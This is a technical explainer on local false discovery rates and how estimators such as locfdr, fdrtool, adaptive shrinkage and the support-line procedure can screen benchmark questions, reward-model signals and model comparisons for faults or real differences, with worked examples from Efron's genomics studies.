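# Local false discovery rates for screening benchmark and reward-model signals

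## What is being screened, and what a local false discovery rate says about it

The local false discovery rate, or lfdr, is the estimated probability that chance alone produced the result of one statistical test among many. The statistician Bradley Efron and his colleagues proposed it in 2001, when new laboratory devices had begun to measure thousands of genes at once and researchers had to decide which apparent differences between patients and healthy people to follow up. People who evaluate AI systems now have equally long or longer lists of questions, scores and human judgments, some of which are untrustworthy. The evidence that the lfdr can find the untrustworthy entries is largely indirect, because no published study appears to have run an lfdr estimator on millions of these questions, scores or judgments.

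### Benchmarks, reward models and preference pairs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers run a model on all of them and usually report the share it gets right. The full results form a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Some columns are unreliable because the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong, or the grading software marks correct answers as wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier audit of GSM8K, a widely used test of mathematical reasoning, which found that about 5% of the questions were invalid. Revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom of the ranking to second from the top. Reading every question by hand is rarely practical, since a benchmark can be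 as large as MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

A reward model scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment, and developers use those scores to train or rank other models. It learns from preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that an annotator preferred. In the usual design the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the difference between the two numbers becomes a probability:

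P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Human and machine annotators make mistakes, so some labels mark the worse response as better. The collections are also very large. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained their reward models on the 26 million that remained after curation.

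All of these are signals, meaning measured quantities that people use to judge a model, and their number grows quickly. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, covers 30,578 questions and 29 models, which makes 886,762 results. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 reward models on five subsets of a benchmark under ten perturbations, which are deliberate changes such as typing errors in the prompt or a translated answer. That gives 26 × 10 × 5, or 1,300, combinations. The public repository described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) held results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. The number of comparisons between models grows faster still, since n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses 45 models from that repository that all answered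 the same 16 tasks. Comparing every pair on every task would take 990 × 16, or 15,840, tests.

One model's answer to one question is a single 1 or 0, which is too little data for a test, so the number of tests depends on how the results are grouped. The 886,762 results could support 30,578 tests of individual questions, with 29 answers behind each, or 406 comparisons between models, with tens of thousands of answers behind each. Public data are often sparser than this. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* reports 36 benchmarks and 165 models in the part of the repository that stores individual answers. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs there have any results, and 59% of model pairs share no benchmark.

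### From one test to a million

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis (or null), which is a default claim such as "these two models are equally accurate". The p-value is the probability, if the null were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The z-value expresses the same information on another scale. If the null is true and the theory is right, z-values follow the standard normal curve, so about 95% of them fall between −2 and 2. A z-value of 3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0027.

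*A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) explains why that 0.0027 is not the probability that the null is true. That probability also depends on how often nulls of this kind are true and on how z-values are distributed when they are false. We can't learn either from a single test, but we can learn enough about both from a large collection of similar tests, which is the one real advantage of having a million of them.

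The better-known disadvantage of running many tests is that false alarms accumulate. At the customary threshold of 0.05, a test of a true null raises a false alarm one time in twenty, so a hundred such tests produce about five false alarms and a million produce about 50,000. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of a million tests requires a p-value below 0.00000005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%, but it misses most real effects. The textbook chapter *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates* describes a prostate cancer study of 102 men and 6,033 genes, in which only four genes meet the Bonferroni threshold.

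Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict criterion in 1995. Their procedure allows some false findings but limits the false discovery rate (FDR), which is their expected share of the list. The analyst picks a level q, often 0.1, and sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest. The analyst then finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at or below q × i / N, and rejects the null for that test and every test with a smaller p-value. If the p-values of the true nulls are independent of one another, the expected share of true nulls on the list is at most q. On the upper tail of the prostate data, with q at 0.1, the procedure picks 28 genes, while Holm's method, a slight improvement on Bonferroni, picks 7 at the same nominal level. The q-value of a test is the smallest q at which the procedure would put that test on the list.

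That guarantee applies to the list as a whole, and an example in Breheny's lecture slides, *Local false discovery rates*, shows how badly it can transfer to one member. A statistician runs 1,000 tests and gets a smallest p-value of 0.001. With q at 0.1, the smallest p-value has to be at or below 0.0001, so there is nothing to report. The statistician then adds ten tests whose nulls are already known to be false. The p-value of 0.001 now ranks eleventh out of 1,010, its threshold rises to about 0.0011, and it passes. The FDR of the eleven findings is below 10%, but any false one is likely to be the original result. An evaluator could accidentally do the same thing by pooling a few dozen grossly broken benchmark questions with a thousand doubtful ones, because the broken questions make it easier for the doubtful ones to be flagged.

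### The two-groups model

The lfdr attaches a probability to each test, and it does so through a very simple picture of where z-values come from. In the two-groups model, a share π0 of all tests have true nulls, and their z-values follow a density f0, a curve whose height shows how common each value is. The other tests follow a different density, f1. The mixture of the two is the curve behind the histogram that an analyst actually sees:

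f(z) = π0 f0(z) + (1 − π0) f1(z)

Now take a narrow interval of width d around some value z. The probability that a test is null and lands in the interval is π0 f0(z) d. The probability that any test at all lands there is f(z) d. Bayes' rule divides the first by the second, the width cancels, and what remains is the probability that a test is null given its exact z-value:

lfdr(z) = π0 f0(z) / f(z)

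Because the formula does not contain f1, an analyst looking for bad questions needs no theory of what bad questions look like, provided that f can be estimated from the data and f0 is correct. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) gives a simple example from a prostate study, in which 17 genes have z-values between 3.1 and 3.3. If 93% of all genes are null and null genes follow the standard normal curve, about 2.68 null genes should fall in that range by chance, so the lfdr there is 2.68/17, or 0.16. Fitting a smooth curve to the whole histogram gives 0.24 at the same place, which indicates how rough an estimate from 17 genes is. Choosing f0 is harder, because real null cases do not always follow the standard normal curve. Analysts sometimes estimate an "empirical null" from the bulk of the data instead.

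A benchmark question is either sound or broken, so it is odd to give it a probability of being sound. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the lfdr as a relative frequency: the expected number of true nulls at a given z-value, divided by the expected number of all tests there. An lfdr of 0.16 then means that roughly one in six of the tests with that z-value has a true null. The definition needs no prior beliefs, but it treats all tests at a z-value alike, so an analyst who knows more about one of them should adjust its lfdr. Efron gives a formula for this. Suppose 90% of genes are null on average and one gene has an unremarkable lfdr of 0.40. If the investigators had good reason beforehand to give that gene even odds of being null, its lfdr falls to 0.069. Similarly, the lfdr should be lowered for a benchmark question that several users have already complained about, and raised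 for one that three experts have checked.

### The average of a list and its weakest entry

The FDR of everything beyond a cutoff, the tail FDR, follows from the same model. It is the total of π0 f0 over all z-values beyond the cutoff, divided by the total of f over the same range. Since π0 f0(z) equals lfdr(z) × f(z), that ratio is an average of the lfdr, in which each z-value counts in proportion to how many tests land there:

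tail FDR = average of lfdr(Z) over all tests with Z beyond the cutoff

The lfdr is usually lowest for the most extreme results and rises towards the cutoff, so flags near the cutoff are more likely to be false than the average flag, sometimes much more likely. Suppose 100 questions are flagged, 90 with an lfdr of 0.01 and ten with an lfdr of 0.6. The average lfdr is only about 0.07, but about six of the ten flags with the higher lfdr are false.

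Simulations show gaps of this size under ordinary conditions. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, reran the kind of experiment that Benjamini and Hochberg used in 1995. In some settings the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure held the FDR at 5% while its last discovery was false more than 30% of the time. With 64 tests, three quarters of them null, and q set to 0.2, the weakest rejection was more likely to be null than real. Xiang and colleagues simulated 3,000 tests with 150 real effects and found that a test with a q-value of 25% was null about half the time. In Breheny's leukemia data, a 10% cutoff yields 1,635 findings when applied to the tail FDR and 986 when applied to the lfdr.

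The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is still valid, and for someone who will act on a list as a single batch, the average may be all that matters. Someone who has to decide whether to delete, repair or keep each question needs the lfdr. If a false flag is λ times as bad as a missed case, the best simple rule is to flag every question with an lfdr of at most 1/(1 + λ). Efron's usual cutoff of 0.2, which he admits is subjective, corresponds to λ = 4. When a flag only sends a question to a human reviewer, wasting a few minutes may be no worse than missing a fault, and the cutoff could reasonably rise to 0.5. Automatic deletion calls for a much lower cutoff.

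### Difference tests and fault tests

AI evaluation has two kinds of null, and a low lfdr is good news under one and bad news under the other.

In a difference test, such as a comparison of two models on a benchmark, the null is "no real difference", and a high lfdr marks a comparison that nobody should rely on. In a fault test the null is "this signal is sound", and a low lfdr marks a probable fault. The audit by Zang and colleagues is a fault test. For each preference pair, they measured how confident a reward model was in the better answer before and after a perturbation. Their null is that the average drop in confidence is zero. To see what chance alone would produce, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual drops many times and compared the real average with the results. A drop too large for chance reveals a weakness in the reward model. They then limited false alarms with a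 variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so their guarantee applies to the list of findings as a whole, not to each finding. Truong and colleagues use related logic to look for faults in benchmark questions. Models that do well overall should tend to do better on each sound question, so a question that strong models miss and weak models get right deserves a second look.

Confusing the two sorts would be a serious mistake, because discarding everything with a high lfdr removes shaky comparisons in the first case but healthy questions in the second.

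A high lfdr can result from too little data as well as from a true null. In the prostate study, an estimated null share of 93% implies that about 422 genes have real effects, but only 51 genes have an lfdr of 0.2 or less. Efron estimates that the truly affected genes have an average lfdr of about 0.68, and he expects that a rerun of the study would give a list of about 50 genes that barely overlaps with the first. Small samples cause the same problem when comparing models. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 82%, and each answers its own random sample of questions. The z-value for the difference will be around 0.5 with 200 questions each, which looks like noise, but around 5 with 20,000 each. A high lfdr in the smaller study therefore shows only that 200 questions were too few to detect the difference, not that the models are equal.

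Two different models are probably never exactly equal. Breheny quotes the statistician John Tukey, who thought it foolish to ask whether two effects differ, since they always do "in some decimal place". Tukey preferred to ask whether the evidence is strong enough to trust the sign of the difference, which here means which model is ahead. On that view, the "null" comparisons on a leaderboard are those with differences too small to detect or to care about, and the null share π0 will depend on how much data each comparison has. Fault tests have a similar weakness. If a question has 29 answers and a high lfdr, the test has not detected a fault, but the question may still have one.

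A low lfdr also has limits, since it makes only chance an unlikely explanation. Batzner and colleagues note that evaluators have reported two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8. With some 14,000 questions, a gap that wide has a z-value above 20, and any reasonable estimate of its lfdr would be practically zero. The difference is real, but it came from running the evaluation with two different pieces of software on the same model.

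## How the estimators compute a probability for each test

The lfdr of a test is π0 f0(z) / f(z), and an analyst has to estimate or assume each of these three quantities. The mixture density f is the easiest to estimate, because every test contributes to the estimate. The null share π0 is harder to estimate, but when most tests are null, errors in it change the lfdr little. The null density f0 causes most of the problems, because a modest error in it can add or remove every finding in a study.

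### Fitting a smooth curve to the histogram

Efron's package locfdr, written for the statistical language R, begins by cutting the z axis into narrow bins and counting the z-values in each. For the prostate data Efron used 49 bins of width 0.2. If N is the number of tests, Δ the bin width and x_k the midpoint of bin k, the expected count in that bin is roughly

ν_k = N Δ f(x_k)

so a curve through the counts is also an estimate of f, apart from the constant N Δ. The raw counts are too jagged to use directly. Bins far from zero may hold two or three tests, or none, and a ratio with such a count in the denominator jumps about from one bin to the next. Efron therefore assumes that the logarithm of f is a polynomial:

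log f(z) = β0 + β1 z + β2 z² + … + β7 z⁷

The package fits the coefficients by ordinary Poisson regression, which any general statistics package can run. It treats each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, and picks the coefficients that make the observed counts most probable. A polynomial of degree two would force f to be a normal curve. The higher powers allow heavier tails, where most of the detectable non-null cases are.

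The density of the z-values is easier to estimate than most because the random noise in each z-value blurs any sharp feature of the underlying effects, which makes the density unusually smooth. In a simulation with 1,500 tests, a tenth of them non-null, Efron found that the estimated lfdr at z = 3 had a standard error of about 0.01, or 8% of the true value of 0.12. The density is less certain to be smooth for benchmark questions. A test built on a few dozen right-or-wrong answers can produce only a limited set of z-values, so their histogram will have spikes that a polynomial can't follow.

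The polynomial also does nothing to keep the results in order, so a more extreme z-value can occasionally get a higher lfdr than a less extreme one. Strimmer (2008), in *A unified approach to false discovery rate estimation*, avoids this by fitting the density of the p-values instead. Null p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so their density is flat with height 1, and the formula shortens to

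lfdr(p) = π0 / f(p)

Non-null cases pile up near p = 0, so f should decrease as p increases. Strimmer plots the share of p-values at or below each value of p as a rising staircase, then fits the lowest concave curve that never goes below it. This curve is made of straight segments, and the slope of each segment is the estimated density. Because the slopes can only decrease, a smaller p-value never gets a larger lfdr, and the analyst has no bin width or polynomial degree to choose. The slope near p = 1 can fall below π0, which would imply an lfdr above 1, so Strimmer first moves any part of the staircase that is inconsistent with the estimated π0. In his simulations with 200 tests, the lfdr errors from his package, fdrtool, were similar in size to those from locfdr, so the way of fitting f does not decide which approach is better.

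### Estimating the null share from the centre

Both packages estimate π0 by assuming that nearly all tests with z-values close to zero are null, which Efron calls the zero assumption. A standard normal curve has 68.3% of its area between −1 and 1. If 65% of the observed z-values fall in that range, the estimate of π0 is about 0.65/0.683, or 0.95. For p-values, the corresponding region is the flat part of the histogram near p = 1.

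Some non-null cases also fall near zero, so the estimate of π0, the share of nulls, tends to be too high. In Efron's simulation the true share was 0.90, and the two fitting methods in locfdr gave averages of 0.92 and 0.93. This raises every lfdr by 2 or 3%, which is conservative and rarely changes a decision. Benjamini and Hochberg's original procedure in effect sets π0 to 1.

### Fitting the null itself

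The theoretical null, N(0,1), is the obvious choice for f0 and the only one available for a single test. Some analysts prefer a permutation null. They shuffle the group labels many times, recompute all the z-values after each shuffle, and use the resulting histogram as f0. The random sign flips that Zang and colleagues used in their audit of reward models are a similar method. Permutation protects against oddly shaped data, but it usually gives a null close to N(0,1) even where the real histogram looks quite different. Shuffling also breaks up the hidden correlations and unrecorded differences between subjects that may have distorted the real z-values.

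An empirical null keeps the normal shape but lets the data set its mean δ0 and standard deviation σ0. Efron (2007), in *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates*, describes two ways of finding them. The one he calls central matching uses the fact that the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola:

log(π0 f0(z)) = constant + (δ0/σ0²) z − z²/(2σ0²)

If the zero assumption holds, log f should look like this parabola near z = 0. The package fits a parabola to the smooth curve there. The curvature gives σ0, the tilt then gives δ0, and the height gives π0. Efron's example is a study of the activity of 7,680 genes in four men with HIV and four without. The fitted coefficient on z² was about −0.88, compared with −0.5 for a standard normal curve. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.75, and the fit also gave a mean of −0.11 and a null share of 0.93. Forcing N(0,1) onto the same histogram gives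 a null share of about 1.2. No share can exceed 1, so this estimate is a sign that the theoretical null is too wide.

The alternative, maximum likelihood fitting, takes only the z-values inside an interval such as −2 to 2, assumes that all of them are null, and finds the truncated normal curve that makes them most probable. On the HIV data it gave a mean of −0.12, a standard deviation of 0.79 and a null share of 0.96. It estimates the mean more precisely than central matching, but its estimates depend on the interval. Strimmer's package chooses the interval from the data, aiming to exclude non-null cases.

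Small differences between these fits affect the number of findings. When Strimmer ran both packages on the HIV data, fdrtool estimated a standard deviation of 0.79 and reported 119 genes with an lfdr below 0.2, while locfdr estimated 0.75 and reported 160.

The spread of all the z-values can overestimate the spread of the null. *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, the 2004 paper by Efron that introduced the empirical null, gives an example with 444 z-values from a study of whether six HIV drugs cause mutations at 74 sites in the virus. Half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, a standard robust measure of spread, was 1.47. The central peak's standard deviation was only 1.20, and the overall measure was larger because real drug effects had stretched the tails.

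### How much the null changes real results

The prostate data are the favourable case because their fitted null, with a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 1.06, is close to the theoretical null, so Efron kept the theoretical one. Of the 51 genes with an lfdr of 0.2 or less, 26 have positive z-values and 25 have negative ones. On the negative side, the lfdr is 0.20 at z = −3.39 and falls to 0.01 by z = −4.4.

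Theory fits several of his other examples badly, and the number of findings then depends heavily on which null the analyst uses:

| Study | Tests | Fitted null (mean, SD) | lfdr cutoff | Findings with N(0,1) | Findings with fitted null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity and HIV infection | 7,680 | −0.11, 0.75 | 0.2 | 20 | 151 |
| Gene activity in two types of breast cancer | 3,226 | −0.02, 1.58 | 0.1 | 35 | 0 |
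| HIV drugs and viral mutations | 444 | −0.35, 1.20 | 0.1 | 53 | 35 |
| Proteins in heart disease patients | 230 | −0.02, 1.29 | 0.2 | 6 | 1 |
| Pass rates in Californian high schools | 3,748 | −0.35, 1.51 | 0.2 | about 600 | 75 |

In the HIV infection data, the theoretical null, N(0,1), is too wide, so it misses real effects. A z-value of −2.5 looks unremarkable under N(0,1) but lies more than three standard deviations from the centre of the fitted null. Using the theoretical null removes all the findings with negative z-values.

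A null that is too narrow instead makes null cases look like discoveries. Efron (2009), in *Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?*, examined 20,426 genes in 44 healthy people and 19 heart patients, and fitted a null with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 1.57. If every gene were null, about 55 z-values would fall beyond ±3 under the theoretical null, N(0,1), but more than 1,100 would under the fitted null. An analyst using the theoretical null would mistake most of these for discoveries. Correlation between the samples is one likely cause of the extra width.

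The drug study shows the same thing at a single point. Near z = −3, the fitted histogram has 6.37 cases per bin. The theoretical null accounts for 0.62 of them and the empirical null for 3.90, so the estimated lfdr is either 0.10 or 0.61. (Efron left π0 out of this calculation, which makes both figures slightly too high.)

The school data are the closest of these to a comparison of AI models. For each school, Efron took the pass rate of advantaged students minus that of disadvantaged students, subtracted the typical gap of 19 percentage points, and divided by the usual standard error for a difference between two proportions. An evaluator who compares two models' accuracy on a benchmark does nearly the same calculation. The central peak of the schools' scores was one and a half times as wide as theory predicts. The theoretical null flagged about eight times as many schools as the fitted one,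 a result Efron calls "completely untrustworthy". He suspects that the extra width came from unrecorded differences between schools, or from a lack of independence between the results of students in the same school. Benchmark questions written from the same source or template could easily have the same effect.

Efron does not recommend the empirical null in every case, because it assumes that non-null cases are rare. He calculated how much non-null cases could widen the central peak if the theoretical null were correct. When at least 90% of tests have a true effect of exactly zero, the peak's standard deviation can't exceed 1.04. A standard deviation of 1.22 would require 30% of the tests to be non-null. So a peak as wide as 1.2 means either that the theoretical null is wrong or that real effects are common. The second explanation is quite plausible on a leaderboard where most models do differ,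 and an empirical null would then treat small but real differences as noise.

The empirical null also makes the lfdr estimates less precise. In the simulation with 1,500 tests, the standard error of the lfdr at z = 3 rose from 8% to 25%, because the tail of a normal curve is very sensitive to its width. A 1% increase in σ0 raises the null density at z = 3 by about 8%, and Efron's estimates of σ0 had a standard error of about 3%.

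These estimators assume that one null distribution fits every test in the list. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, gives a counterexample from a study that compared brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others at 15,443 locations. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with q at 0.1 picked 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron analysed the halves separately, the same procedure picked 281 locations in the front half and none in the back. The fitted nulls had different means, 0.06 for the front and −0.29 for the back. In one strip near the front, all the z-values were shifted upwards, perhaps because of a bias in the scanner. A null fitted to that strip alone left no findings there.

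A million model comparisons would probably come from dozens of benchmarks with different question formats and grading software, so the safer course is to fit a null to each benchmark that supplies at least several hundred tests. For a smaller group A, Efron adjusts the pooled estimate:

lfdr in A at z = pooled lfdr at z × (A's share of null cases at z) / (A's share of all cases at z)

This requires the analyst to assume that group A has the same null distribution as the other tests, because group A has too few tests to estimate a separate one.

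### Adaptive shrinkage and the local false sign rate

A z-value combines the size of an effect and the precision of its measurement in one number. Adaptive shrinkage, which Stephens (2016) presents in *False discovery rates*, instead takes two numbers for each test, an estimated effect b and its standard error s. A three-point lead in accuracy with a standard error of one point would be b = 3 and s = 1.

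Stephens assumes that the true effects have a unimodal distribution with its peak at zero, so that small effects are more common than large ones. He builds this distribution from a spike at exactly zero, with weight π0, and a large set of normal curves centred on zero, with weights π1, π2 and so on. The standard deviations τ1, τ2 and so on are fixed in advance and run from very small to very large. Only the weights are unknown, and the software chooses those that make the observed estimates most probable, with a slight push towards a large π0 for caution. Writing N(b; 0, v) for the height at b of a normal curve with mean 0 and variance v, the lfdr of a test is then

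lfdr = π0 N(b; 0, s²) / [π0 N(b; 0, s²) + π1 N(b; 0, τ1² + s²) + π2 N(b; 0, τ2² + s²) + …]

This is the same ratio as before, except that both parts now depend on the precision of the individual test.

Suppose we compare two models with accuracies near 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions and on another of 14,000. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points on the small benchmark and 0.5 on the large one. Suppose also that half of all such comparisons have no true difference and that the rest have true differences with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 12-point lead on the small benchmark and a 1.5-point lead on the large one both give z = 3, so locfdr would give them the same lfdr. Under these assumptions, however, the lfdr is 0.31 for the 12-point lead and 0.06 for the 1.5-point lead. The 12-point lead is more likely to be due to luck because true differences that large are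 very rare.

Imprecise tests can also distort the results for precise ones. Stephens simulated a list in which half the tests had a standard error of 1 and the other half a standard error of 10. Adding the imprecise half made locfdr and another standard package, qvalue, less confident about the precise half, while adaptive shrinkage gave nearly the same answers as before. This advantage depends on the assumption that true effects are no larger where measurement is poor, which will be wrong if small benchmarks are also hard ones on which models differ widely. Stephens's software can estimate from the data how effect size varies with standard error, and in one version of the model the tests are again ranked in the same order as their p-values.

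He also proposes a different quantity to report. The local false sign rate, or lfsr, is the probability of getting the direction wrong when forced to call an effect positive or negative:

lfsr = the smaller of P(effect ≥ 0) and P(effect ≤ 0)

Suppose the posterior probabilities are 0.95 that model A is worse than model B, 0.03 that they are equal and 0.02 that A is better. The lfdr is the probability that they are equal, 0.03. An evaluator would call A worse and would be wrong if the models were equal or A were better, so the lfsr is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The lfsr is never below the lfdr, because an effect of zero counts as an error whichever sign the evaluator picks. For the 12-point lead above, the lfsr is 0.37.

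The lfsr is a practical version of Tukey's question about which model is ahead, and it is less sensitive than the lfdr to a bad estimate of π0. No dataset can distinguish effects of exactly zero from minute ones, so Stephens regards the data as giving only an upper bound on π0. For a test with z = 0, the lfdr could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on π0, but the lfsr is at least 0.5 if positive and negative effects are equally common, because z = 0 is no evidence about direction.

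Adaptive shrinkage suits difference tests better than fault tests. Differences between models plausibly cluster around zero and become rarer farther out. Broken questions could form a separate clump far from zero, because a wrong answer key causes every strong model to be marked wrong at once. In one set of simulations with two such clumps, Stephens's method slightly underestimated π0, which makes the lfdr too low. The standard version also assumes the theoretical null is correct, and Stephens warns that a less cautious method may make matters worse when that null is wrong. His software handled 100,000 tests in about 20 seconds on a laptop, and the time grows in proportion to the number of tests.

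### One million comparisons

Suppose an evaluator runs a million comparisons between models. In 95% of them there is no real difference, and the z-values follow N(0,1). The z-values of the other 50,000 follow N(3,1). One comparison has z = 3.

The height of the standard normal curve at 3 is 0.00443, so the null part of the mixture is 0.95 × 0.00443, or 0.0042. The non-null curve peaks at 3 with height 0.399, so the non-null part is 0.05 × 0.399, or 0.0199. The lfdr is 0.0042/(0.0042 + 0.0199), about 0.17. About 1,280 null cases and 25,000 real differences lie beyond 3, so the upper-tail FDR is about 0.05.

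If the null cases instead have a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the drug study, and everything else stays the same, the null curve's height at 3 rises to 0.0146 and the lfdr becomes 0.41. About 5,900 null cases exceed 3, and the upper-tail FDR is 0.19.

An evaluator who still assumes N(0,1) will not get those figures, because the extra null cases in the histogram raise the estimate of f while the numerator stays at 0.0042.

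| At z = 3 | Null SD is 1.0 | Null SD is 1.2 | Null SD is 1.2, analyst assumes 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lfdr | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Null cases above 3 | 1,280 | 5,900 | 1,280 |
| Upper-tail FDR | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The findings therefore look more reliable than they did when the theory was right. The last column assumes the evaluator knows that π0 is 0.95. Estimating π0 from z-values between −1 and 1 would give about 0.83 and lower the reported lfdr further, to 0.11.

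More tests reduce random error. A bin of width 0.2 around z = 3 would hold about seven of a thousand comparisons, give or take 38%, and nearly 6,800 of a million, give or take about 1%. But the extra data only make the evaluator more certain of 0.12, when the correct answer is 0.41.

The same arithmetic favours the empirical null on very long lists. Efron's standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so the 25% error at 1,500 tests would fall to about 1% at a million, provided that the comparisons are close to independent and share one null. An analyst with a few hundred tests might reasonably prefer the steadier theoretical null, but fitting the null to a million tests sacrifices almost no precision. A million tests also make it easy to check whether the theoretical null holds. In this example, the bin around zero would contain about 12,600 fewer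 comparisons than N(0,1) predicts, which is about fifty times the variation expected from chance.

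## Theory: unknown nulls and common faults

In the example of a million comparisons, nearly all the remaining error came from a wrong null density f0. Lfdr-based screening has strong proven guarantees when the analyst knows f0. If the analyst has to estimate f0 from the same z-values being screened, some of these guarantees fail and some kinds of fault become impossible to detect.

### With a known null

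The lfdr is calibrated, as Xiang and colleagues proved for their relative-frequency definition. On average, 30% of tests with an lfdr of 0.3 have true nulls, and the share matches the lfdr at every other value too. Calibration alone is a weak property, since a forecast that gave every test the overall null share π0 would also be calibrated. But the lfdr is the most detailed calibrated forecast available from a test's own z-value, because every other calibrated forecast is an average of the lfdr over some group of z-values. These results apply to the true lfdr, and the calibration of an estimate depends on how accurately π0, f0 and f are estimated.

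The cutoff of 1/(1 + λ) comes from comparing two expected costs. Suppose a missed fault costs 1 and a false alarm costs λ. Flagging a test then costs λ × lfdr on average, and leaving it alone costs 1 − lfdr. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

λ × lfdr ≤ 1 − lfdr, or lfdr ≤ 1/(1 + λ)

When λ is 4, 0.2 is the right cutoff for the lfdr but a poor target for the FDR. A list of 100 flags with 20 false ones gains 80 from the true flags and loses 20 × 4 = 80 from the false ones, so it is no better than an empty list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure therefore needs a level below 0.2 at this λ, but the best level depends on the unknown density f1.

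Thresholding an estimated lfdr usually carries no guarantee for a finite number of tests. The support-line procedure of Soloff and colleagues does carry one. The analyst sorts the n p-values, picks a level ℓ, and computes p(k) − ℓk/n for each rank k, where p(k) is the k-th smallest p-value. The analyst then finds the rank with the lowest result and rejects the null for that test and all those before it. If no result is below zero, there are no findings. Here are the six smallest of ten p-values, with ℓ = 0.2:

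| Rank k | p-value | p-value − 0.02k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −0.019 |
| 2 | 0.004 | −0.036 |
| 3 | 0.010 | −0.050 |
| 4 | 0.045 | −0.035 |
| 5 | 0.080 | −0.020 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.130 |

The support line selects the top three tests, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg at the same level selects the top five. If all ten nulls were true, we would expect about 0.7 p-values between 0.010 and 0.080. Only two fall there, those at ranks 4 and 5, so the chance that each is null could be as high as 0.35, well above 0.2. Benjamini-Hochberg includes them because the first three findings are strong enough to bring down the average. The support line is equivalent to fitting Strimmer's concave curve with π0 set to 1 and keeping every test with an estimated lfdr of at most ℓ.

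The proof of the guarantee is short. Soloff and colleagues show that a test with a true null has a probability of exactly ℓ/n of being the last one on the list, whatever the other p-values are. There are π0 n such tests and only one test can be last, so the probabilities add up:

P(last finding is false) = π0 n × ℓ/n = π0 ℓ

Xiang and colleagues call this probability the boundary false discovery rate. If smaller p-values are always stronger evidence, the last finding is the weakest, and π0 ℓ is the expected value of the highest lfdr on the list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives no comparable guarantee. In an example in *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026), the procedure holds the FDR at 0.2, but up to eight of its last ten findings may be false.

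The support line also fixes the problem in Breheny's example, where adding ten tests with obviously false nulls turned a p-value of 0.001 into a finding. At level 0.1, the next p-value could join those ten on the support line's list only if it were within about 0.0001 of them, so 0.001 stays off. *A minimally adaptive Support Line procedure* (Mostow, Ignatiadis and Xiang, 2026) points out that stronger evidence in some tests can even have the opposite effect and push weaker tests off the list.

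The guarantee requires p-values that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null, and AI evaluations often don't meet this condition. A few dozen right-or-wrong answers give p-values that are too coarse, as do permutation tests with few shuffles. Xiang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the guarantee fails for such p-values. Their remedy for permutation tests is to replace each p-value with a random number between it and the next lower possible value.

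The p-values must also be independent, which is doubtful when the same models answer every question. Mostow and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that weaker conditions for the exact bound were "not yet well understood". Their refinement raises the level by a factor of n/(n − 1), a negligible increase for a million tests. In *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*, Mostow and Xiang (2026) gain more power by first estimating the number of true nulls, but their proof also assumes independence.

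### Two explanations for one histogram

All of this requires a known f0. Without it, two different mixtures can have exactly the same total density f, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, construct such a pair, with 80% of tests null in both mixtures. In the first, the null z-values follow N(0,1) and the non-null z-values all lie in the tails, beyond about ±1.27. In the second, the null z-values have a standard deviation of about 1.70 and the non-null z-values all lie between about −1.27 and 1.27.

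The lfdr at z = 3 is about 0.09 under the first mixture and exactly 1 under the second. An analyst who assumes the first mixture will flag the test with some confidence, but if the second is correct, the flag is certain to be a false discovery.

The second mixture, in which non-null cases cluster more tightly around zero than null cases, could occur on a leaderboard. Two versions of one model may give the same answer to almost every question, and a standard error that treats their answers as independent would then be far too large. The z-values from many such pairs would cluster near zero, even though the models in each pair are not exactly equal.

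### The n/log n limit

Roquain and Verzelen used this ambiguity to prove a general limit. They assume n independent tests, of which n − k have null z-values that follow a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation σ. The other k are non-null and can follow any distributions. They compare an analyst who doesn't know θ and σ with one who does and uses them to run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. As n grows, the uninformed analyst can keep the FDR at the chosen level and still find as large a share of the non-null cases if k is much smaller than n/log n, but no procedure can do both if k is much larger.

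In the favourable case, a simple method is enough. The analyst estimates θ by the median of the z-values and σ by the median distance from that median divided by 0.674, then runs Benjamini-Hochberg with these estimates.

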